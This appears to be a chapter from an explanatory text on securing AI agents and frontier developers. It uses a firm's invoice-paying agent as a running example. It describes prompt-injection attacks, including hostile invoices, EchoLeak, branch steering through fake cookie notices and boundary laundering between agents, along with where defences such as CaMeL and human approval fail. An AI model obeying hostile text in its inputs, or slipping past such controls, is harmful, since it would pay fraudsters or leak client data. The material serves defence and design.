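Experts have rated stronger models more favourably. In *Auspex* (2025), eight specialists reviewed threat models that an AI tool had written for them, and mostly agreed that the threats were realistic and the tool helpful. But reviewers can easily miss what a plausible list leaves out. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs, which are similar to attack trees, drawn by people and models. For one target, GPT-4o's graph was "overly simplistic", while Claude Sonnet 4's was comprehensive and included the attacker's trial and error. Newer models have since replaced both.

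The accounting firm could reasonably ask an AI model for a first draft of its threat model. The draft will probably include prompt injection and forged invoices, but it will omit the agent's ability to edit the supplier list unless somebody tells the model about it. The most useful facts in the firm's threat model came from looking at how the firm works.

### Do more lists mean fewer breaches?

The newsletter Resilient Cyber expected its readers to call MAESTRO "yet another framework", but defended it. The complaint is partly justified. MAESTRO grew from seven layers to ten in 16 months. Mauri and Damiani had already used the name STRIDE-AI for a different method in 2021. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in October 2025, and EC-Council, a certification body, has since counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) also adds AI-focused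 techniques to MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks.

Overlapping lists slow people down and cause confusion. No Starch Press tags data poisoning with three codes from three OWASP lists. One of them, LLM03, means training-data poisoning in the older language-model list and supply-chain risk in the 2025 edition. If a report cites the code without the year, a reader could look up the wrong problem.

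Defenders of the catalogues reply that attacks change and people need common names for them. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, has found that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a switch to monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, which should make a long list easier to use.

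These are good reasons to keep one list up to date, but they are not evidence that lists prevent breaches. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 and, from 337 candidate papers, selected eight on methods that suit AI systems. Six of the eight supported their method with a case study, one with a proof of concept and one with a usability study. None of these designs can show whether companies that used the method suffered fewer breaches.

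Such evidence would be hard to get because serious breaches are rare at any one company, and companies that make threat models probably take more care in other ways too. A large developer could assign some of its product teams to use a method and others not, then compare the number of flaws that independent testers found in each group's products. Until somebody does this, the case for threat modelling rests mainly on the low cost of fixing a flaw at the design stage. That more easily justifies spending an afternoon on the firm's agent than working through five catalogues.

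### Scores that look exact

Many methods end by scoring each threat. STRIDE-AI multiplies likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In its case study, prompt injection scored 4 × 5 = 20. Scores of 20 and above are critical in the paper's text, but only scores above 20 are critical in a figure caption, so the study's main finding is critical under only one of these definitions. An analyst who rated the likelihood at 3 would have reached a score of 15, which is "high" rather than critical.

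Severity scores can vary widely depending on the judgements behind them. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives different severity scores for attacks that waste a model's computing budget, depending on whether the attacker needs high privileges or none. Microsoft and the US vulnerability database also gave different scores to the same flaw, EchoLeak.

Multiplying impact by likelihood also hides important differences. On STRIDE-AI's scale, a catastrophic leak that is very unlikely scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a trivial loss of quality that is almost certain, and both count as "low". Microsoft argues that this gives false comfort in very large systems, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It advises ranking threats by impact alone and using likelihood to decide how to respond.

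The accounting firm is much smaller. If its agent handled 200 emails a day, a random one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in 14 years, and the firm could sensibly put other risks first. But a fraudster can cause a failure deliberately, by testing invoices on the same product and sending the firm one that worked.

Scores are still useful for ranking threats roughly, if the analyst records the assumptions behind them and checks whether a small change would alter the order. In the firm's attack tree, the bribe would remain more expensive than the forged email even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of three. The costs of deceiving the agent and deceiving an employee differ by only $250, and the figures are invented, so the firm should prepare for both.

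## Security controls built into an AI system's design

The accounting firm now knows what could go wrong with its agent and can turn to Shostack's third question, what to do about it. Using the attack tree, the firm has already identified one change, which is to remove the agent's right to edit the supplier list and make the payment tool reject any account that is not on it. A hostile invoice may still fool the model into requesting a payment to a stranger, but a few lines of ordinary code will check the account number against the list and block the payment. Engineers call this approach, in which the system's structure limits the damage whatever the model writes, security by design.

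### Why structure differs from training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, and a firm can add a filter for suspicious text. Both make successful attacks rarer, but they depend on a learned judgement about wording, and attackers have beaten both by adapting their wording. The check in the payment tool depends only on one number, so no argument in an invoice can change the result.

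Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, advises designers to treat the model as malicious and rely on the agent's tools and permissions to limit the harm it can do. This saves a lot of analysis, because the limit holds whether the model obeys instructions in a hostile letter, has a backdoor or misreads a vague request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the more specific rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Text is untrusted if the firm cannot vouch for whoever wrote it, which includes most of what arrives in its mailboxes.

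Structural controls can also fail, because programmers make mistakes and each check protects only one route. The EchoLeak attack got past Copilot's list of approved image addresses by going through a service on the list. But a programmer can read, test and repair a rule like that, whereas nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will respond to a new input. Training and filters are still worth having because they reduce how often attacks reach the structural controls.

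### Fewer permissions, for less time

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The firm originally gave its agent one account that could open every mailbox and folder. In the new design, the agent works with the permissions of whichever employee made the request. A temporary worker who asks it for the payroll file is refused, just as she would be if she tried to open the folder herself. The firm also added a daily limit on total payments to the existing limit of $1,000 per payment.

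The firm also replaces its permanent bank password with credentials that each work for one payment and expire after ten minutes. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen cloud logins within four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version. A ten-minute credential stolen at the start could have expired by then. The time limit would not have helped a victim whose computer was still running the malware, because the attacker could have stolen each new credential as it arrived.

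The main drawback of these measures is the work they require. Somebody has to decide what permissions each job needs. If a permission is too narrow, nobody may notice until just before a deadline, when the quickest fix is to give the agent its powerful account back.

Least privilege also does not stop an attacker from misusing the permissions an agent needs, a limit that matters more for agents than for most software. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions somebody has authorised. The firm's agent needs to read tax returns and send email. An attacker who makes it email a tax return to a stranger uses only those permissions, so the firm must also control how the agent combines them.

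### Isolation and the Rule of Two

Isolation blocks the agent from systems it doesn't need to reach. The firm moves the agent to a separate virtual machine that can connect only to the model's provider, the mail system and the bank. The firm also stops the chat window from loading outside images. The agent then can't follow a link to a supplier's website to download a bill, so an employee has to download it or add the site to the list of allowed connections. The firm should also test the isolation by trying to send harmless data out from inside, since Copilot's sandbox failed to stop ReLeak's code attack.

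Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for deciding what to isolate. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise it or another reliable check must be in place. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful changes, such as a false payment or a deleted folder.

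The accounting firm's agent has all three properties. The firm could let it read mail only from known suppliers, but criminals sometimes take over suppliers' mailboxes. The agent could not do its job without access to client records or the bank. The most practical choice is to have the agent prepare payments and messages, and to have a person release at least the riskier ones.

Meta counts properties per session, and a session that starts with an empty context can safely have a different pair. The firm still has to watch what passes between sessions, because if the agent reads the post in one session and leaves a note for another that makes payments, the note may contain the attacker's text. Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or milder effects of prompt injection, such as false statements in an answer.

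### Separating planning from reading

An AI agent that reads untrusted text before deciding what to do next lets whoever wrote the text influence that decision. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to prevent or limit this influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Nothing, if it arrives in the result |
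| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Alter the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify what the reading model extracts |
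| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once they have served their purpose | Influence the first step but not the later answer |

One of their examples resembles the accounting firm's problem. An agent has to find the month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions in one hostile file could get the agent to collect other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can still get the hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending an ordinary invoice.

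Each pattern makes the agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

### How CaMeL pays an invoice

CaMeL is the best-known code-then-execute design. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and other institutions, described it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL adds data tracking to the split between a planning model and a reading model. Suppose an employee asks the system to pay this month's invoice from Hill Printing, an approved supplier.

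1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program to find Hill Printing's latest invoice, extract the amount, look up the company's account in the supplier list and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes every tool call.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and must answer in a set form, in this case a number.
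4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the answer.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policies. One policy might allow a payment only if the account number came from the supplier list.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to pay another account and forward the client list, they never reach the planning model. The reading model may treat them as commands, but it can return only an amount, and the program has no step that forwards a client list.

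The tags help prevent attacks that separation alone would not stop. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program searches a chat channel for Bob's email address and sends a message to the address that the reading model finds. An attacker who posts in the channel could supply a false address, and the program would follow its plan exactly but write to the wrong person. A policy can block the message because the address is tagged as coming from an untrusted source.

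### What the design guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this for agents to mean that an agent can take only the steps in a plan based on trusted information. Untrusted text may affect which of the plan's branches the program follows, but it cannot add a new one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports the use of tags with a mathematical model in which changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

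These guarantees differ from a low attack rate on a benchmark because they follow from how the software works. They hold even for wording that nobody has tried yet. But they depend on several conditions:

- The employee's request must be safe, so an employee who pastes a stranger's text into it can undo the protection.
- The interpreter must work correctly.
- The tools must do what their descriptions promise, and the firm's payment tool might not after a malicious update.
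- Somebody must write sensible policies and maintain them, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge as a burden.

False content can also do harm without breaking any guarantee. A dishonest supplier's invoice might cause the reading model to extract $980 when the visible total is $98, and the overpayment would still go to an approved account. A client's letter might cause the agent to leave a missed deadline out of its summary. Rescorla calls such designs a partial solution at best, since they can block harmful actions but cannot prevent text in a paper from causing a model to review it favourably.

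Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks and an undefended agent completed 84 per cent, a reduction of about one twelfth. This is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL well. The benchmark's tools have clear names and predictable outputs, so a planner can write the whole program in advance.

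### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so a plan that breaks one may fail only after hours of work. CaMeLoT checks the plan before it starts. It maps every path the program could take and tests rules about the order of events on each path. The accounting firm could require a phone call before every payment to a changed account, or require that the agent eventually pays each invoice it opens or hands it to a person. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

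Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models, but improved some small open models by up to 19 per cent.

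Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that works within the agent's plan. Most such plans include a step to close any cookie notice. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the reading model then gives the advertisement's position as the place to click. The agent clicks there, as planned, and is taken to the attacker's website. Policies give little help, because the screen position of a click doesn't show what the click will do. The researchers tried cross-checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but their attacks exposed weaknesses in both checks.

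Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap in systems where agents give work to other agents. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details from a database that contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then included them in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as to the colleague. The researchers call this boundary laundering because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes between agents.

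Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The attack on the applicants' details shows that even an average as low as 0.2 per cent can hide a weakness that an attacker could use deliberately. The experiments used no data policies, so they tested only whether hostile text could change the agents' plans.

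Shumailov, one of CaMeL's inventors, also worked on the screen and multi-agent studies, so some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the design. However, both studies report the design's failures in detail.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

Human approval seems the simplest control. Before a consequential action, the software stops and waits for an employee to confirm. An employee who checks the action before confirming it can catch attacks that no policy covers.

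Suppose an AI agent asks an employee for approval 60 times a day and one request in 3,000 is fraudulent. She will see a fraudulent request about once every 50 working days. If she approves everything without reading it, she will be right 99.97 per cent of the time. If she spends 20 seconds checking each request, she will use 20 minutes a day and will nearly always find nothing. She will soon get into the habit of skipping the checks, and her experience will give her no reason to stop.

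Even people who keep looking miss rare problems. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. The fraudulent invoices in this example are 30 times rarer than those tools, although checking invoices is a different task from searching pictures.

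Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. The firm can reduce the problem by asking for approval less often, perhaps only for payments to a new or changed account, payments over $1,000 and messages that send client records to an unfamiliar address. If that produces three requests a day, the employee can spend two minutes on each and still use less time than before.

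The content of the approval screen matters as much as the number of approval requests. If the model writes the explanation for a payment, text that an attacker put in an invoice may influence it, so the employee could be reading the attacker's argument for approval. The payment tool should instead supply the payee, the account, the amount and the date the supplier's details last changed. A different employee from the one who requested the payment should approve it.

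### Logs and a way to undo

Logging may help prevent a second false payment, though it cannot prevent the first. Microsoft recommends recording prompts and their context, and linking each action to the input, agent, tool or data source behind it. The accounting firm's old log named only the agent. The new one also records which employee made the request and which documents were in the prompt, and the software stores it where the agent cannot change it. Because the log now contains extracts from client records, it also needs protection.

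The firm can undo an action only if someone has time to notice the mistake. It can hold the day's payments until four o'clock, delay outgoing messages by ten minutes and keep deleted files for a month. These delays annoy people, particularly near a deadline. They also cannot bring back a tax return that has already been sent, so the firm needs stronger preventive controls for disclosure than for deletion.

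### The redesigned agent against its nine threats

The firm can now go back to its threat table and check what each change achieves.

| Threat | Main control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A false invoice in a real supplier's name | The payment tool pays only accounts on the list | An employee whom the attacker persuades to change the list |
| Hostile text that makes the agent add a supplier and pay | The agent cannot edit the list, and it plans before it reads | A wrong amount paid to a real supplier |
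| A departing partner who alters an account number | Another person approves each change after a phone call | Two people who collude, or one who does not check |
| A temporary worker who asks for the payroll file | The agent uses her permissions | A folder with the wrong permissions |
| An intruder at the model's provider | The agent sends the provider only the records each task needs | Everything that it still sends |
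| A malicious update to the payment tool | The firm reviews updates, and the bank enforces the payee list and daily limit | Changes on the toolmaker's own server, within the bank's limits |
| A tax return emailed to a stranger | A policy restricts where client data may go | A wrong address in the client's own record |
| An employee who denies requesting a payment | The log names the requester | Shared or stolen logins |
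| A flood of false invoices | Limits on each sender, and a separate queue for known suppliers | A flood from many addresses |

The controls are strongest against prompt injection and misuse of the agent's permissions, where the firm's own software makes the decision. They do much less against the intruder at the model's provider, because the firm cannot design the provider's systems. Several of the remaining risks involve people, so passkeys, phone calls and careful approval are still as necessary as before.

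Chu's survey gives a general reason to combine controls. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the system's governance, and argues that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The firm's payee list, for example, cannot reveal a backdoor in the model, even if it blocks one of the backdoor's effects. Chu also sorted published work by layer and by how long an attack takes to unfold. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, although researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven.

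### Do secure designs make agents less useful?

People buy agents to save themselves work, and every control in this design gives some of that work back to them. Rescorla argues that each capability that makes an agent more useful also makes it more dangerous. A firm that finds its secure agent irritating may switch the controls off and end up less safe than if it had chosen milder ones.

How serious the drawbacks are depends on whether somebody can plan the task before reading the untrusted text. Paying a known supplier follows the same steps every month, so CaMeL's method should have little downside for the firm. But if an employee forwards a client's letter and asks the agent to deal with whatever it contains, a planner that cannot read the letter cannot choose the right actions. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of such designs. For such tasks, the agent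 could suggest actions for the employee to choose from, which is slower but prevents an outsider from choosing them.

Better models may reduce the loss in task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss under multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. But some of the loss is permanent, because better planning will not help when the necessary information exists only in the untrusted text.

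The usual comparison also overstates the value of the undefended agent, because it counts the tasks completed when nobody is attacking. If an undefended agent completes 84 per cent of its tasks but pays a fraudster once a month, the firm may prefer a defended one that completes 77 per cent. If the agent only summarises public news, the firm could easily prefer the undefended one.

### What guidance and law require at the design stage

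In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partner agencies from other countries. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, recommend that organisations at the design stage make staff aware of the risks, model the threats, design for security as well as function, and consider security when choosing an AI model.

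The European standard EN 304 223 builds on those guidelines and on a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), separates provisions an organisation "shall" meet from those it "should" meet. This distinction affects several of the accounting firm's controls.

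| Control | Wording in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Shall |
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Shall |
| Analyse threats and manage the risks | Shall |
| Log the actions of the system and its users | Shall |
| Build in the means for human oversight | Should |
| Make sure that a known good state can be restored | Should |

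ETSI requires organisations that rely on human oversight to control a risk to build and maintain technical measures that support that oversight. A system that lets people approve requests without reading them would be hard to defend under this provision. ETSI also requires developers to tell their customers about threats the developers cannot resolve, which would include prompt injection for most language models.

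Even a "shall" provision binds only organisations that choose to follow the standard, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223, but their adoption does not oblige companies to follow it. The accounting firm could oblige its supplier to do so by writing the standard into their contract.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the measures must cover data poisoning, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, though a hostile invoice is arguably an input designed to cause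 a mistake. It requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, but does not prescribe a design such as CaMeL.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Under the amending regulation, published by EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. A system on the market before its deadline generally has to follow the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Makers of products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count that compliance towards Article 15 where the requirements overlap.

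The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Paying suppliers' invoices does not appear to be one of them, so Article 15 probably won't apply to the accounting firm's agent. Article 15 probably would apply if the firm began using the agent to rank job applicants, and most of the duties would fall on the system's provider. The General Data Protection Regulation already separately requires a firm in the EU to protect clients' personal data with measures that suit the risk, whether or not it uses AI.

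## Security levels for the companies that build frontier models

The accounting firm can write a security standard into its supplier's contract, but it cannot control the servers of the company that trained the model. That company's weights are worth stealing, so it also faces attackers who would never target a twelve-person firm. RAND defined five security levels for such companies, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the defences needed to withstand attackers of the operational capacity (OC) with the same number, from amateurs at OC1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at OC5.

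The levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of a model's weights. RAND left out poisoned training data, most prompt injection and the misuse of customer accounts, so the accounting firm could not judge from a developer's level how safe its clients' letters are.

### How a measure gets its level

RAND scored how feasible each of its 38 routes to the weights was for each category of attacker, and counted any score above 1 out of 5 as feasible. A security measure first appears at the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks. For example, if a route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, the measure that blocks it first appears at SL3, and SL4 and SL5 include it too.

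This threshold is cautious because a score of 2 is enough. It helps explain why SL4 is much more demanding than SL3. A company that expects a state attacker has to account for the eight routes that need an OC4 attacker, which a company expecting only criminals and insiders can ignore.

RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts, because measures affect one another and any of them can fail. Some requirements therefore don't follow from the scores. For example, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who breaks through one layer meets another with different weaknesses.

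General frameworks, such as NIST's, increasingly let each organisation decide what it needs. RAND chose a more prescriptive list because companies left to themselves can differ widely on what "secure" means, and the theft of a dangerous model could harm the public. It accepts that a fixed list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses, and says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

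### What changes from SL1 to SL5

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login step, access controls, regular updates, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage of weights, restricted interfaces, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
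| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, encryption during use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

The first two levels mostly require a company to apply ordinary security measures well and everywhere. At SL1, RAND advises against home-made security products, which are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. At SL2, the company moves every copy of the weights to a few monitored servers, a step that many later controls depend on. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

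A company at SL3 has to assume that an attacker may already have a login or know about a flaw the company has missed. It therefore limits how many people can reach the weights and what they can do with them. A researcher testing a model, for example, sends questions to a service that runs beside the weights and gets answers back. The service has no command for downloading the weights. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that a company should assume someone will eventually find a flaw in anything it leaves exposed.

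At SL4 the company uses hardware instead of software to enforce rules at the most critical points, because a state with a large stock of zero-days may be able to take over the software. One important measure is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and lets only a protected part of the processor read it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it. With confidential computing, an intruder who used an administrator's login to copy the server's memory would get scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next strategic step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for production use with frontier models.

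As well as protecting the computers, SL4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, a ban on unauthorised devices and a security team with the authority to refuse compromises on security.

RAND defines SL5 more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of top states' highest-priority operations. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and even approved staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. The exception is the copies that serve customers, which have to be reachable online. To protect those, RAND recommends developing a sealed device that would hold the weights and answer requests through a narrow interface. In 2024 it judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

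The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed proposals, and a company that implemented all the measures for either level would still not know how well it would withstand a real intelligence service.

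### How a traffic limit buys time

Model weights are so large that a company can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic, a defence that rarely works for other secrets. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, an intruder could copy them out in about 4.4 hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

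An intruder who starts at midnight on the faster connection finishes before the staff arrive. On the slower one, a security team that notices the transfer after three days can stop it when about 16 per cent of the file has left, and a model missing most of its weights would probably be useless. But the limit only delays the theft, and the intruder still gets the whole file if nobody checks the traffic for three weeks.

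A thief can also shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely. This might reduce the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and the transfer would then take less than five days. Ten separate connections with the same limit would carry the original file out in under two days, so the company has to limit the total rate as well as the rate of each connection. These limits don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so SL3 also includes searches of the premises for unauthorised devices.

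RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging. Who is right depends partly on what the servers have to send. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 10 megabits per second allows roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text per second, ignoring transmission overhead. A server that only answers questions in text could work within that limit, but it would be too low for a server that produces video or a research cluster that regularly moves checkpoints to another data centre.

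When Anthropic introduced its current class of protections, the ASL-3 standard, it included limits on outgoing bandwidth. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic has since set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Staff must approve the connections a job needs, instead of trying to list the ones it should not have.

### Levels for insights

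A traffic limit offers almost no protection for algorithmic insights. The text of a 30-minute conversation is about 27 kilobytes, which would pass through the 10-megabit connection in a fiftieth of a second, and anyone who took part in the conversation could leak the insights without using the connection. Storing everything on one server doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers have to know the insights to use them.

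Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined a separate set of levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five categories of attacker. They identified 44 routes by which insights can leak. The ISL levels add to the levels for weights, partly because someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to infer some of the techniques behind it. A company that thinks attackers are more likely to want its weights can still aim for, say, level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

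From ISL2 upwards, the central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person has only the part they need. A new training method might have three components: a way to choose data, a change to the architecture and a schedule for the training run. If everyone in the research department knows all three, one talkative employee could give a rival the whole method. Dividing the components among three teams, so that each knows only one, forces the rival to find a source in every team. It also means that most employees could not reveal the whole method even if threatened.

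The first two insight levels are close to good practice elsewhere in the industry and impose little burden. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, an insider-threat programme and separate network segments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers could probably start on all of this now. ISL4 and ISL5 would change daily life far more, with shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

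Dividing knowledge also makes research harder. In the example, a fault in the data might look like a fault in the training schedule, and the team trying to fix the schedule would not be allowed to see the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and documents as well as one set of files. They leave each developer to judge which insights warrant these restrictions.

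### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

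Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outsider cannot easily see how many copies of the weights exist or whether two people really approve each request. Without that information, the rating could be too high or too low, since an outsider can overlook failures as easily as controls.

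The broader finding that neither company could reliably stop a capable state depends much less on access, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, explains that Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies broadly at SL3, below what they would need against states.

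The August document lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people, physical security keys, a list of permitted programs and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but blacked the caveats out and did not reveal which six. There is a good reason for the redaction, since publishing a control's weaknesses would help attackers. But because of it, readers cannot tell a strong control from a weak one and have to rely on assessors who can see the full version.

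The document describes an incident in April 2026 in which contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. Mythos Preview remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed any weights or customer data. The controls on the weights may have worked as intended, but SL3 also expects a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself.

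### Other developers' commitments

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework based its security recommendations on RAND's scale. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

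The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used its own categories instead. It required a set of security controls for models with "High" capability in a dangerous area. For a model that reached "Critical" capability, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate security controls.

Both policies make security depend on what a model can do, so somebody has to decide when a model is capable enough to require stronger security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, reported that capability levels set in advance had turned out to be far more ambiguous than the company expected. When the evidence is ambiguous, a developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to decide that it doesn't yet need stronger security.

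The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes its models' weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a file that anyone can download. Moonshot still has reasons to protect a model before its release, prevent tampering with the official files, and keep its training methods secret, but it chooses to publish most of what SL4 and SL5 would protect.

### Who is a "sophisticated insider"?

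Anthropic has used the phrase to cover more than the trained spy it suggests. In the May 2025 version of its policy, the company promised controls against "basic" insider risk, defined as the risk from people without lasting or temporary access to the systems that process weights. That promise would not cover an engineer with a grudge and no special skills whose job came with such access. If the August 2026 document uses the phrase in the same way, the exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal the weights.

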